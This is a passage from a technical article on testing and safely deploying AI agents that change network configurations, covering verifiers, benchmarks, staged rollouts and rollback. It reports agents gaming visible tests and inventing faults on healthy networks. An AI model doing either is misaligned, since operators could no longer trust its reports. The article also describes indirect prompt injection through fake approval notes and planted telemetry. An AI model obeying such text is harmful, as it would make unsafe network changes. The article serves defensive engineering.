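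Retrying lets more wrong filters through, an effect that none of these accuracy figures isolates. Suppose half of an agent's drafts are wrong, and the verifier passes every right draft and 2% of the wrong ones. With one draft per request, 500 right filters and 10 wrong ones get through per thousand requests. With up to three drafts, about 865 right filters and 17 wrong ones get through. The share of wrong filters among those accepted stays at about 2%, but only if each new draft is as easy to judge as the last. An agent that keeps adjusting a draft until it passes may end up with errors that the verifier can't detect, like the third draft that blocked both halves of the block. This risk is a reason to limit the number of drafts and to check more than the agent's feedback mentions.

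### The same check in a power grid

The counterpart of a configuration change in a power grid is a switching action, such as opening a line so that a crew can repair it. Power divides among all the available lines according to physical laws, so opening one line changes the flow on others. A power-flow solver computes the new flows. In a common simplification, known as the DC approximation, the flow on the line between points i and j is

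f = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / x

where θ is the voltage angle at each point and x is the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. The solver finds the angles at which the power entering each point equals the power leaving it. It then compares the flow on every line with that line's limit.

A grid must also survive the sudden loss of any one element, such as a line, transformer or generator. Engineers call this the N−1 rule. To test it, the solver removes each element in turn and repeats the calculation.

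Suppose a power station sends 300 megawatts (MW) to a city over three identical lines, each with a limit of 160 MW. An agent proposes to open line 1 for repair.

| Situation | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Within limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Line 1 open | 0 | 150 | 150 | Yes |
| Line 1 open, line 2 fails | 0 | 0 | 300 | No |
| Line 1 open, station sends 150 MW less | 0 | 75 | 75 | Yes |
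| The same, and line 2 fails | 0 | 0 | 150 | Yes |

The proposal passes the simple test but fails the N−1 test, and the counterexample is the loss of line 2. The agent repairs its plan by first asking generators inside the city to produce 150 MW more, so the station can send 150 MW less.

A network verifier can check every possible packet at once, but each run of the solver covers only one pattern of supply and demand. If the city's demand rises by 30 MW and the station supplies it, the loss of line 2 would put 180 MW on line 3 and the repaired plan would fail. The plan therefore has to pass at the highest demand operators expect during the repair. The DC approximation also ignores voltage levels, which need a fuller calculation.

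Grid operators have run such studies for decades, but on plans drawn up by people and conventional software. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed power systems, communication networks and other fields, and listed limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring as a gap in all of them.

### What a pass proves

A pass proves that the change satisfies the stated properties in the environments that the verifier examined, provided that the model behaves like the real routers and the inputs match the real network. Fogel and colleagues say that under these conditions Batfish raises no false alarms and misses no violations. They make exceptions for bugs in the routers themselves, environments that nobody supplied, and features that the model lacks. Batfish warns its users when it encounters such a feature.

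The model can be wrong even about features it covers. Brown and colleagues found that most of these errors came from behavior that no manufacturer had documented. They rarely met errors caused by small differences between versions of router software, which people commonly blame. For example, a configuration may tell a router to apply a policy that isn't defined in the file, and the router might then accept every route or reject every route. An agent that misspells `TO-PROVIDER` when attaching the filter would create similar uncertainty. The Batfish team now builds small test networks with real router software, adds unusual settings on purpose, and compares the results with the model every day. This has greatly reduced the errors, though it can't rule them out.

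A passed check can also become unreliable when its inputs go out of date. Suppose the verifier reads the routers' tables at 14:00 and an engineer changes them at 14:05. The result of the announcement check may no longer hold, but the filter check's result does because that check doesn't use the tables. Another controller's actions can also override an approved change. In a demonstration by Bimo and colleagues, an operator asked for a lower speed on one slice for ten minutes, then two minutes later asked for a lower speed on another slice. The second policy replaced the first, which had eight minutes left to run.

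A verifier can enforce only the rules it is given, so finding invariants through hazard analysis is very important. When MeshAgent was asked to remove a switch from a data center, the model's code deleted the switch but left its ports behind, connected to nothing. A rule against isolated equipment, which the person making the request hadn't thought to mention, catches this mistake. Other mistakes break no general rule. Of 18 errors that the researchers classified, 7 were logic errors, such as averaging over the wrong set of connections. Such errors can produce a valid network that isn't the one the engineer asked for.

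With more rules, a complete search also finds more violations that nobody cares about. Brown and colleagues mention a check that one machine can reach a service, which can fail because a switch correctly drops packets with forged source addresses. A long list of such violations can hide a real fault, and an agent may waste its three drafts trying to fix them.

The translation from intent to specification can also go wrong. As Brown and colleagues note, "set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" has at least four meanings, depending on whether each "set" means all of its members or only some. The intent behind the route filter is ambiguous in the same way, since "the provider should learn the customer's block from our routers" could mean from all three routers or from any one of them. If the verifier checks only that the provider learns the block from at least one router, it will pass a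 change that leaves out router C.

The verifier can miss an error if the agent writes both the filter and the specification it is checked against. Suppose the agent misreads the customer's block as 203.0.112.0/24 and puts that prefix in both. The verifier then passes a filter for someone else's addresses because it matches the specification. Zhang and colleagues recommend separating the software that proposes changes from the software that executes them. The same separation should apply to the specification, so the gate should take the expected prefix directly from the customer register.

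Finally, the checker can have bugs. *MeshAgent* prints an example test program meant to confirm that every item in a data center sits inside the right kind of parent, such as a port inside a switch. As printed, the program reports success as soon as it finds one correctly placed item, without checking the rest. A language model writes structural tests like this one, and MeshAgent's procedure runs them on the network data but doesn't require a person to review them. Running the test on a correct network would not expose this bug, because the test would pass with or without it, so someone has to run it on a network that contains errors.

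Zhou, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that one mistaken invariant can spoil the answers to many requests, and they found that sets of invariants without human review gave less stable results. Batfish has a stronger defense. It has two separately built engines for analyzing where packets go, one for sets of packets and one for single packets, and its developers test them against each other.

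### The Facebook outage of October 2021

Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021, which did not involve an AI agent, shows what can happen when a checker fails. According to figures cited in *MeshAgent*, the outage affected 2.9 billion users for more than six hours.

According to Facebook (2021), the company's 2021 outage began during routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that links its data centers. A command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity instead took down all of its connections. Facebook had an audit tool to stop harmful commands, but a bug kept the tool from stopping this one.

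An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that translate names such as facebook.com into addresses. The sites announce the addresses of these servers to the internet through BGP, and withdraw the announcements if they lose contact with the data centers, since that usually means the site has a fault. When the backbone went down, the sites lost contact and withdrew their announcements, so nobody could reach the name servers even though they were still running.

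Engineers couldn't get into the data centers remotely because the normal and emergency networks were both down. Many of their diagnostic tools also relied on the unreachable name servers. Facebook sent people to the buildings, where physical security measures slowed them down. After restoring the backbone, engineers had to bring services back gradually, because a sudden jump of tens of megawatts in power use could have damaged equipment. The company had practiced for the loss of a whole region, but never for the loss of the backbone.

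The account leaves out the details most useful to anyone designing a gate. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a Facebook spokesman declined to add anything. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tool wrongly approved the command, failed to run, or flagged the command but failed to block it. Each fault would need a different remedy.

Still, some lessons carry over to network agents. Facebook's command was meant to take a measurement but changed the network, so an operator should configure the router itself to block writes from an agent's read tools. The name servers' withdrawal rule was sensible for a single faulty site but harmful when every site applied it at once. A verifier that checked only the command's direct effect on the backbone could have missed this second stage, because the name servers' response was in neither the command nor the router configurations.

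The gate also needs regular tests. An operator can submit a filter ending in "le 32" every day and suspend the agent's right to install anything if the gate accepts the filter. The gate should also refuse a change when the verifier crashes, times out or meets a feature it can't model. These measures would reveal a gate that has stopped working, but not a bug that affects only changes nobody has thought to try, so even a change that passes should go to one router first.

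## Testing the agent before it touches the live network

The gate checks one change at a time. Before giving the agent a tool that writes to routers, the operator also needs to know how the agent performs over hundreds of requests, including some where the ticket is wrong, a reading is stale or somebody is trying to mislead it. Four kinds of trial can show this without putting customers at risk.

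| Trial | What the agent works on | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Records of a past incident or change | Whether the agent finds a known cause or avoids a known mistake | What would have happened if the agent had acted |
| Emulated network | Real router software on ordinary computers, with planted faults | Whether the agent's actions work and what they break | Whether the planted faults resemble real ones |
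| Digital twin | A synchronized model of the operator's own network | The likely effect of a change on this network today | Anything the twin models wrongly |
| Shadow running | Live requests and data, but nobody applies the agent's proposals | How the agent handles the real mix of work | The effects of its actions |

### From replay to shadow running

For a replay, the operator could take every route-filter change from the past two years, restore the configurations and tables from just before each one, and ask the agent to write the filter. The records have to contain all the data the agent might request. If nobody saved router C's table, the agent will fail for a reason that wouldn't exist on the live network. Famous incidents are a poor choice because their causes may be in the model's training data, so the agent could repeat the cause without diagnosing it.

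In *Aether*, Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026) recreated past incidents from an internet provider's network to test agents that check other people's changes. They also wrote eight scenarios, each with one correct and one faulty change, and ran every combination ten times with differently worded requests. The system detected all the errors and took six to seven minutes. A faulty change counts as blocked if any test fails, even an irrelevant one, so the team also measured whether the test meant to catch the main problem failed. Operators should measure this too, because an agent that blocks a bad filter for the wrong reason may let the next bad filter through.

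An emulated network lets the agent make changes and see their effects. Emulation reproduces the quirks of each manufacturer's software, but it takes far more computing power than a mathematical model, so emulated networks are usually small.

In shadow running, engineers do their work as usual, preferably without seeing the agent's proposals first, and the operator then compares their changes with the agent's proposals. A filter that differs from the engineer's isn't necessarily wrong, so the operator runs both through the verifier and has someone examine the cases where the effects differ. Shadow running can't show how the agent would react to the results of its own writes, such as an installation on router B that fails halfway.

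### When the twin is wrong

A digital twin is useful only if it matches the real network closely enough for the decision at hand. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) describes a five-step check. The operator chooses the measurements and an acceptable error for each, runs the same test on the network and the twin at the same time, decides in advance which runs to discard, collects the data with one fixed script, and compares the distributions. For the route filter, the measurement is the list of prefixes each router announces, and the acceptable error is zero.

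The twin needs to match the live network after changes as well as during quiet periods, because the agent will use it to predict what changes will do. The operator can check this whenever engineers change the network, by applying the change to the twin first and then comparing the twin's prediction with what the real routers do.

Optical networks are among the harder networks to copy. *Large language models for optical network O&M* (operations and maintenance, 2026) reports that inaccurate fiber data and crude amplifier models limit the precision of their digital twins. Most of these twins also cover only the physical transmission of light, and do less well on capacity, delay and service guarantees.

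A twin built by the agent it tests is not an independent check. *Janus* (2026) proposes a single agent that builds the twin, infers missing information, and then uses the twin to plan and evaluate its own actions. This makes construction faster, but the agent's wrong inferences carry over into the twin. If the agent wrongly infers that router C's table contains no /25 halves, the twin will show that the "le 32" filter leaks nothing from C.

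Adding more checks doesn't guard against errors in the digital twin if all the checks use that twin. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) describes this problem in a simulation of instrument handling, where several checks may accept the same error because they share one biased model. It proposes calibrating the simulation against independent physical measurements.

### Reading the final state of the network

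An agent's statement that it has finished is weak evidence that the network works. Comparing its configuration text with a reference answer is also unreliable, as the two nearly identical versions of the route filter show. Recent benchmarks therefore let the agent work on an emulated network and then test the network itself.

*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) gave four models five tasks, from basic routing to repairing a BGP filter. An agent had up to 100 turns and 30 minutes. Software then checked whether the network had the required properties, and checked again after applying the agent's commands a second time. GPT-5 did best, but succeeded in only 24% of its 75 runs. Its success rate was 60% on the basic task, 13% on the two intermediate tasks and 17% on the two expert tasks. The other three models succeeded in 5–12% of runs.

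Newer results are much better. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 96 task templates, each in five versions with different addresses and settings, and gives the agent 20 turns per task. With extra reasoning turned off, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed every test on 85% of the tasks, while Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run locally, did so on 5%. The two benchmarks use different tasks and tools as well as different models, so the gap between their results doesn't measure progress. Neither includes the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

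Liu and colleagues also compared each configuration's output with a reference answer. Turning on extra reasoning for Qwen3-32B raised its pass rate from 23% to 42% but left its textual similarity to the reference at 68%, so comparing only text would not have shown the improvement.

Checking only the final state isn't quite enough, because a network can recover from an outage before the check. Twabi and colleagues describe commands that briefly silence all of a router's interfaces before reopening one. Neighboring routers may drop their sessions in between, but a test that waits for the network to settle would still pass. The researchers therefore also searched the agents' actions for signs of trouble, such as three destructive commands within five steps or the same command four times in a row. At least one such sign appeared in 39% of GPT-5's runs, the highest rate of the four models, partly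 because it attempted more.

### Keeping the tests hidden

If the agent can see the tests, it can satisfy them without achieving what the operator wants, as with the draft that blocked only the two /25 halves. Tests that stay the same for years can also end up in a model's training text.

*NetAgentBench* shows the agent its success criteria, whereas *NetConfArena* shows it the request but hides the tests. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without access to the same verification software that later scored them. With access, GPT-5 mini caused less new damage but also repaired a smaller share of faults, perhaps because it became more cautious.

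An agent that will use a verifier on the live network should also have one during testing. The operator can then leave some requirements out of the verifier and use them only for scoring, so that the agent can't get a good result just by retrying until the verifier accepts its answer.

Hidden tests can still be incomplete. Liu and colleagues checked for unwanted behavior only where the request explicitly forbade it, and they acknowledge that a configuration could pass while leaking routes. The operator should therefore first test the scorer on known bad configurations, such as the "le 32" filter, as it does with the gate.

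### Scoring harm separately

Asadli and colleagues tested repairs on 231 broken networks, the largest with 754 routers and other nodes and about 200,000 lines of configuration. They counted the requirements that the agent restored (F), those it left broken (U), and those that had worked until the agent broke them (R). From these they calculated two scores:

fix score = F / (F + U + R)

regression = R / (F + U + R)

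Suppose a network has 100 broken requirements. One agent restores 48 and damages nothing. Another restores 60 but breaks 25 that were working. Both have a fix score of 48%, but their regression scores are 0% and 20%. An operator who saw only the fix score would have no reason to prefer the first agent.

In the test, GPT-5 mini scored 45% on fixes and 4.4% on regression without the verifier, and 41% and 1.3% with it. An operator who cares most about avoiding outages would choose to use the verifier. However, these scores weight all requirements equally, so an operator should list the worst kinds of damage separately and count each one.

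An agent can also do harm by repairing something that isn't broken. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) gave three agents 200 trouble tickets on emulated networks. When the ticket described a real fault accurately, the agents averaged 0.93 out of 1. They did about as well when it blamed the wrong device or cause, because the real symptoms led them to the fault. But in the 72 cases where the network was healthy and the ticket was mistaken, the agents reported a fault in 11% to 24% of the runs they completed.

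The agents usually disproved the complaint, then kept looking until they found something harmless to blame. Vague tickets made this worse, and the agents reported a fault in 47% of completed runs when the tickets named no device or address. A language model graded the diagnoses, so the 0.93 figure includes some of its errors, but there is little ambiguity in whether an agent reported a fault on a healthy network.

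The test set therefore needs cases where the right answer is to do nothing. For the route-filter agent, one such case could be a ticket in which someone reports that the provider can't see the customer's block, although all three routers are already announcing it.

### Running each task many times

The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. Tseng and colleagues ran every scenario three times, and for 8% of agent-scenario pairs, the score changed by at least half of the full scale between runs.

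GPT-5 had a 60% success rate on the basic task in *NetAgentBench*. If each run is independent, an agent with that rate has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only an 8% chance of succeeding all five times. One successful demonstration is therefore little evidence that an agent will work nearly every time, which is what an operator needs.

The number of repeats a paper reports may also need checking. Twabi and colleagues write that they ran each task 25 times per model, but 75 runs over five tasks is 15 per task, which also fits the percentages they report.

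### How many clean trials are enough

The 3/n estimate used for the risk budget comes from a short calculation. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

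p ≈ 3/n

The table shows what this means for an operator that makes 20 route-filter changes a week, assuming that an emulated trial takes six minutes. That is the average Tseng and colleagues report for their runs on one workstation.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below | Time in shadow running | Time on one emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 15 weeks | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3 years | 12.5 days |
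| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 29 years | 125 days |

Shadow running alone can't support a claim about rare failures, because too few real changes occur. Emulation can, and it isn't very expensive. Tseng and colleagues paid about $165 in model fees for roughly 600 runs, so 30,000 similar runs would cost around $8,000, and they could run in parallel on many computers.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the operator would need around 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If engineers change the agent to prevent that failure, they have to restart the count because the earlier trials tested a different agent.

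The hard part is making the trials independent. Suppose the 300 clean trials are 30 different tasks, each run ten times. If success depends mostly on the task, the operator has effectively tested 30 cases, and the bound is 10% instead of 1%. Without any failures, the operator can't measure how alike the repeats are, so it is safer to count tasks than runs. Changing details such as addresses and settings helps only a little. Liu and colleagues say these changes make memorized answers less useful but don't create fundamentally different situations.

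The bound also applies only to work like that in the test. An agent tested only on accurate tickets could have an excellent record and still report faults on healthy networks. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend a practice from vehicle safety, where engineers define the conditions a system is meant for, detect when it has left them, and switch to a safe fallback. For the route filter, the conditions might be a single address block, one router manufacturer and no redundant providers. A request outside these conditions would go to an engineer, however good the agent's record is.

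### Hidden instructions and false readings

A network agent reads tickets, logs and runbooks, which other people can write to. In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions for the agent in such text, for example a note claiming that a manager has already approved a change. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models with 80 of these attacks, 40 ordinary tasks and 10 properly approved changes. The tools were simulated, so no network was at risk. The table gives the results for some of the defenses.

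| Defense | Unsafe actions under attack | Useful actions under attack | Approved changes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Warnings in the prompt | 25.6% | 72.7% | 100% |
| Second check by the same model | 10.0% | 84.6% | Not tested |
| Configuration tool always blocked | 5.0% | 94.2% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the real approval record | 0% | 99.2% | 100% |

Blocking the configuration tool does well in every column but the last, which is why the test has to include legitimate changes. Without a defense, plausible attacks such as fake approvals led to unsafe actions 97.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% for blunt orders to ignore the rules. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current agents may resist better. The result for the gate depends much less on the model, because statements of approval in the ticket have no effect on the gate.

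The gate let through none of 240 attacks, and Shayoni and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 1.58% on the rate at which attacks get through. The simpler 3/n rule gives 1.25%. But the 240 cases are the same 80 attacks tried on three models, and for 80 cases the rule gives nearly 4%. More importantly, the zero follows from the design, because none of the attacks came with a real approval record and the test assumed that attackers couldn't forge one. Running more attacks of this kind wouldn't test that assumption.

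Attackers also look for a case that works and use it again, so a low average failure rate is only limited reassurance. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) therefore uses three measures: how often an attack succeeds, how often the agent still completes its proper task during an attack, and how often at least one of N attempts succeeds. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

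An attacker who can alter telemetry may lead the agent to a harmful decision that looks reasonable, even if the false data contains no instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which crafted requests planted misleading data in monitoring records and led operations agents to compromise their own systems. Software that cleaned the records according to their expected structure stopped these attacks without reducing normal performance.

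Readings can also mislead without an attacker. *WirelessOpsAgent* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 test cases about mobile networks in which readings might be stale, missing, contradictory or in the wrong units. In 400 of them, the agent should have waited, retried the reading or called an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed going ahead with the change in 357 of those 400. Software that checked the source, age and consistency of each reading stopped all 357 and allowed 194 of the 200 changes that should have gone ahead.

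The same team wrote the cases and the software, which partly explains the perfect record. The software also relies on labels, such as the time of a reading, being accurate, so it wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker who forged them. To test its response to forged labels, the operator has to falsify the labels as well.

In one group of cases, the scorer counted unimportant differences between readings as conflicts, so it marked 39 of 40 correct decisions to proceed as unsafe. The team found the error in an audit after finalizing the scores, and excluded the group from its conclusions about conflicting readings.

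### Retesting after an update

A new model can be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well. Smaller changes can also make an agent worse. When Liu and colleagues turned on extra reasoning for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its pass rate fell from 85% to 74%. One reason was that the model sometimes sent several actions at once, which the test didn't allow, and then gave up when it received an error message. In *FaulT-Bench*, two of the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same basic tools. The one with added troubleshooting playbooks reported faults on 24% of healthy networks, compared with 11% for the one without.

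The rechecks that Zhang and colleagues recommend after an update should therefore also cover changes to settings and tools. If an outside company supplies the model, the contract should let the operator stay on a fixed version until testing is finished.

The old and new agents should do the same tasks, so the operator can see which results changed. If each passes 270 of 300 tasks, the new agent may still have failed 15 that the old one passed, offset by 15 new passes. Someone has to review those 15 new failures, because one of them could be a leaked prefix.

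The retest should also include tasks that neither agent has seen, since engineers may have tuned the prompt to the familiar ones. After each update, the count of clean trials restarts at zero. If the agent needs 3,000 clean trials to keep its installation tool, retesting takes 12.5 days on one emulator, or about 15 hours on 20.

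## Enforcing limits, staging changes and undoing them

An agent can pass thousands of trials and still receive a request on the live network unlike any of them. The operator therefore needs limits that hold whatever the model outputs, and a way to undo changes that turn out badly. A prompt instruction such as "write only to routers A, B and C" is not such a limit, because the agent may misread it or give more weight to a comment in the ticket.

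### Limits outside the model

Narrow tools prevent many mistakes that an unrestricted command line allows. For example, `install_filter(router, draft)` accepts only router A, B or C and the number of a stored draft. Ordinary software sets everything else, including the filter's direction, so the agent can't attach the filter to incoming announcements.

Permissions on the routers still protect the network if the tool has a bug. The tool logs in through an account that can only edit and attach `TO-PROVIDER`, and the agent has no access to the password. Read tools use a separate, read-only account. The operator can also keep the write account inactive until a change is approved, then activate it for that change and let it lapse after an hour.

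Permissions can't express every condition, such as whether an engineer has approved this exact draft. A rule engine can, because it tests each tool call before the call runs. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for such rules. Each rule names the event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and the response if all the conditions are true. A rule for the route filter could look like this in their format:

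```
rule @stop_unapproved_filter
trigger InstallFilter
check
  !matches_approved_filter
enforce
  stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule stops the agent if the filter differs from the one the engineer approved. Someone still has to write the code behind `matches_approved_filter`. A rule can also refer the decision to a person, run a fixed action, or make the model re-examine its plan. Re-examination is only a self-check, so it is too weak for an action that writes to a router.

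Wang and colleagues tested such rules on three kinds of agent, none of which worked on networks. They gave 750 risky instructions to an agent that writes and runs code. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Another 58 programs did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Leaving those out, the rules caught 91% of the programs. When the researchers inspected the flagged programs, they released about one in six as harmless.

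The rules stopped an agent controlling a robot from carrying out any of the dangerous tasks, where it had previously carried out up to 79% in some categories. Its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. With the rules, a self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law or got stuck. Checking a rule's conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical run of the code agent.

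These results cover foreseen harms, since the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, caught 87% of the risky code. Some protected only the files that appeared in the examples. Another banned the robot from pouring anything, even water on a plant. A model that has seen the /25 leak might similarly write a rule too narrow to stop a /26.

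AgentSpec also allows any action that no rule blocks. Because the route-filter contract forbids everything it doesn't list, an operator would need to add a rule that rejects any tool call missing from the contract. AgentSpec works inside the software that runs the agent, so it can't stop a command that reaches the router by another path, and the router's own permissions have to remain in place.

### A simpler controller in reserve

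Some dangers build up over many actions that each look harmless, as when an agent that steers traffic gradually pushes a link toward its capacity. Engineers of safety-critical systems handle this with runtime assurance. In its best-known form, the Simplex design, an advanced controller normally runs the system. If a monitor detects that the system is nearing a limit, a simpler controller that engineers trust takes over. Belter and Głąbowski note that researchers have since extended Simplex to controllers that learn and to groups of controllers.

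The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the harm. Let L be the limit, r the fastest rate at which the load can rise, m the time between the monitor's readings, and h the time the simple controller needs to take effect. The monitor should switch when the load reaches

s = L − r(m + h)

Suppose a link's load can rise by 2 percentage points per second, the monitor reads it every 5 seconds, and moving traffic to another link takes 10 seconds. The switch must happen at 100 − 2 × (5 + 10) = 70% of capacity. If moving the traffic took 30 seconds, the switch would have to happen at 30%, and the agent would rarely be in control. The guarantee fails if traffic can rise faster than the operator assumed.

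A change to a route filter gives no such warning, because a router either announces a /25 or doesn't. The gate has to predict the harm from such changes. Simplex suits agents that continually adjust something, such as traffic paths or power flows.

The simple controller in an aircraft might hold the plane level. Networks have several candidates, and each can do harm in the wrong situation.

| Fallback | When it helps | When it does harm |
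|---|---|---|
| Freeze all automatic changes | The network is healthy and demand is steady | A link is overloaded, or a rollout is half finished |
| Restore the last good configuration | The fault began with a recent change | Other people have changed the router since |
| Move traffic elsewhere | The other equipment has spare capacity | The other equipment has the same fault |
| Close the session with a neighbor | Bad announcements are going out | Customers have no other connection |

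Freezing is often not the safest choice. In the three-line power grid described earlier, losing line 2 while line 1 is open for repair puts 300 MW on line 3, which has a limit of 160 MW. If the controller freezes, line 3 stays overloaded until protective equipment disconnects it, which cuts off the city's supply from the power station.

Moving traffic off faulty servers can spread the fault. On 12 November 2026, servers that handle connections to Microsoft's email service began to fail because of a software bug. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports that traffic management moved users to healthy servers, where the extra load made the same bug more likely to occur. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

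Even without a bug, if ten servers are each at 70% load, losing three fills the other seven. A fallback that moves traffic therefore needs its own limit, beyond which it turns some users away to keep the remaining servers running.

### One router at a time

The contract for the route filter requires the operator to install it on A, then B, then C, with ten minutes of observation after each. Ordinary software should run this rollout, because an agent that judges its own change may explain away a bad reading. Before each installation, the software saves the router's configuration and runs the gate again with fresh readings. It then watches for triggers that the operator set in advance. The thresholds here are illustrative.

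| Reading from the changed router | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes sent to the provider | Anything except 203.0.113.0/24 | Restore within 60 seconds |
| Prefixes sent to the provider | The /24 is still missing after 2 minutes | Restore and call an engineer |
| Session with the provider | It drops | Restore and call an engineer |
| Processor load | Above 80% for 1 minute | Pause the rollout and call an engineer |
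| Any of the above | No reading for 30 seconds | Restore and call an engineer |

The last trigger matters because a missing alarm may only mean that the measurements have stopped. The 60-second limit also determines how often the software must take readings. If restoring a configuration takes 30 seconds, the software must detect a leak within the remaining 30 seconds.

If every change succeeds, the software changes A at 14:00, B at 14:10 and C at 14:20, and finishes at 14:30. If C fails, the contract requires the software to restore A and B as well. That makes sense for a leak, since all three routers run the same line. It makes less sense if only C's session has dropped, because the customer would lose two working connections. The operator should decide in advance how to handle such cases.

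Bilal and colleagues point out that a network can temporarily break its rules while changes are under way, so the intermediate states need checking too. For the first ten minutes, all of the customer's traffic from the provider arrives through A. If A can't carry that much, the rollout will cause congestion even if the filter is perfect.

A change made on only one router can still cause harm beyond it. If A leaks the two /25 halves of the /24, routers elsewhere will prefer them, so A could attract the customer's traffic from the whole internet. Staging still makes the cause easier to find and leaves less to undo.

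A router installation in Arkansas caused the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt flights nationwide on 13 November 2026, according to Associated Press' *FAA Ground Stop Caused by Faulty Router Installation, Officials Say* (2026). Incompatible routers had flooded the FAA's network with messages, according to Associated Press' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026). When a change sends messages to other equipment, the operator therefore also needs limits on the equipment that receives them, such as a cap on how many messages each router accepts from a neighbor.

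### How long to wait

Ten minutes is enough for some faults and useless for others. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any moment and takes m minutes on average, the chance that it appears during a wait of w minutes is

1 − e^(−w/m)

| Average time until the fault appears | Chance that a 10-minute wait reveals it | Wait needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99% | 6 minutes |
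| 1 hour | 15% | 3 hours |
| 1 day | 0.7% | 3 days |

The wait also has to include enough traffic for a fault to show up. If a fault breaks one connection in a thousand, the router needs to handle about 3,000 connections for a 95% chance of at least one failure. At ten new connections per second that takes five minutes, but on a quiet router at night it could take hours.

Many faults appear only under particular conditions. A filter that ends in "le 32" causes no problem on a router whose table has no prefixes longer than the block's, until an engineer splits the block. A fault that depends on heavy load will not appear before the next busy period, so a wait that ends before the evening peak will not reveal it.

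The bug behind Microsoft's outage was of this kind. It came with an update in July that Microsoft deployed in stages over several weeks, and for more than three months nothing went wrong. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) gives three conditions that together exposed it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. (The preliminary report had blamed the reduced capacity on an unrelated issue.)

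*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's load tests had focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where the bug does less damage. No practical waiting time would have caught the bug, but testing heavy traffic and reduced capacity together on the newer machines might have.

A Microsoft executive said that by November the company's usual rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse a change from several months earlier, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behavior. A saved configuration also becomes less useful with age. After three months, restoring router A's old configuration would remove every other change that engineers had made since. It's safer to store the reversal of each change separately and to test from time to time that it still works.

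Delaying a change that closes a security hole gives attackers more time to use the hole. AI models now find flaws so quickly that many organizations can't test every fix. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 repaired about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Several American banks and the National Security Agency had outages in November. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked them to badly implemented fixes. Stanciuc describes a similar account, based on unnamed sources, that her outlet had not verified. Officials said November's outages were not connected.

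None of these accounts shows that an AI agent caused an outage. In them, AI found the flaws, which put people under pressure to hurry. Hurry doesn't explain Microsoft's outage, though, since its update had spread slowly. For urgent fixes, a reasonable compromise is to keep the stages but shorten the wait between them. Running a fix on one router for ten minutes first gives attackers little extra time and still reveals the faults that appear at once.

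### Changes that nobody can take back

Rollback depends on the operator still being able to reach the router. Suppose an agent edits the rules for who may log in to B and accidentally shuts out the management system. The change may take effect without error, but the management system can no longer log in to reverse it. Someone may have to drive to the site, as Facebook's engineers did in 2021.

Many routers protect against this with a feature often called a confirmed commit. The router applies the new configuration and starts a timer. If no confirmation arrives in time, it restores the old configuration by itself. The confirmation should come over a fresh login, because an existing connection may survive a change that blocks all new ones. The agent must not be able to disable the timer or send the confirmation itself.

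A rollback timer doesn't help with some other changes. If an agent deletes the only copy of a configuration or an encryption key, a rollback can't restore it. A software upgrade may convert stored data into a form that the old version can't read. Even the route filter change is only partly reversible. The operator can withdraw a leaked prefix, but distant networks may take minutes to stop using it, and packets already misrouted stay lost or exposed.

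Belter and Głąbowski recommend sorting actions by reversibility before executing them. For a reversible action, the system stores the previous state and the steps for restoring it. Some actions, such as moving a service to another data center, instead need a compensating action, which brings the network to an acceptable state without restoring the old one. If an action can be neither reversed nor compensated for, there is a strong case for leaving it out of the agent's permitted tools, however well the agent does in tests.

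### Several controllers at once

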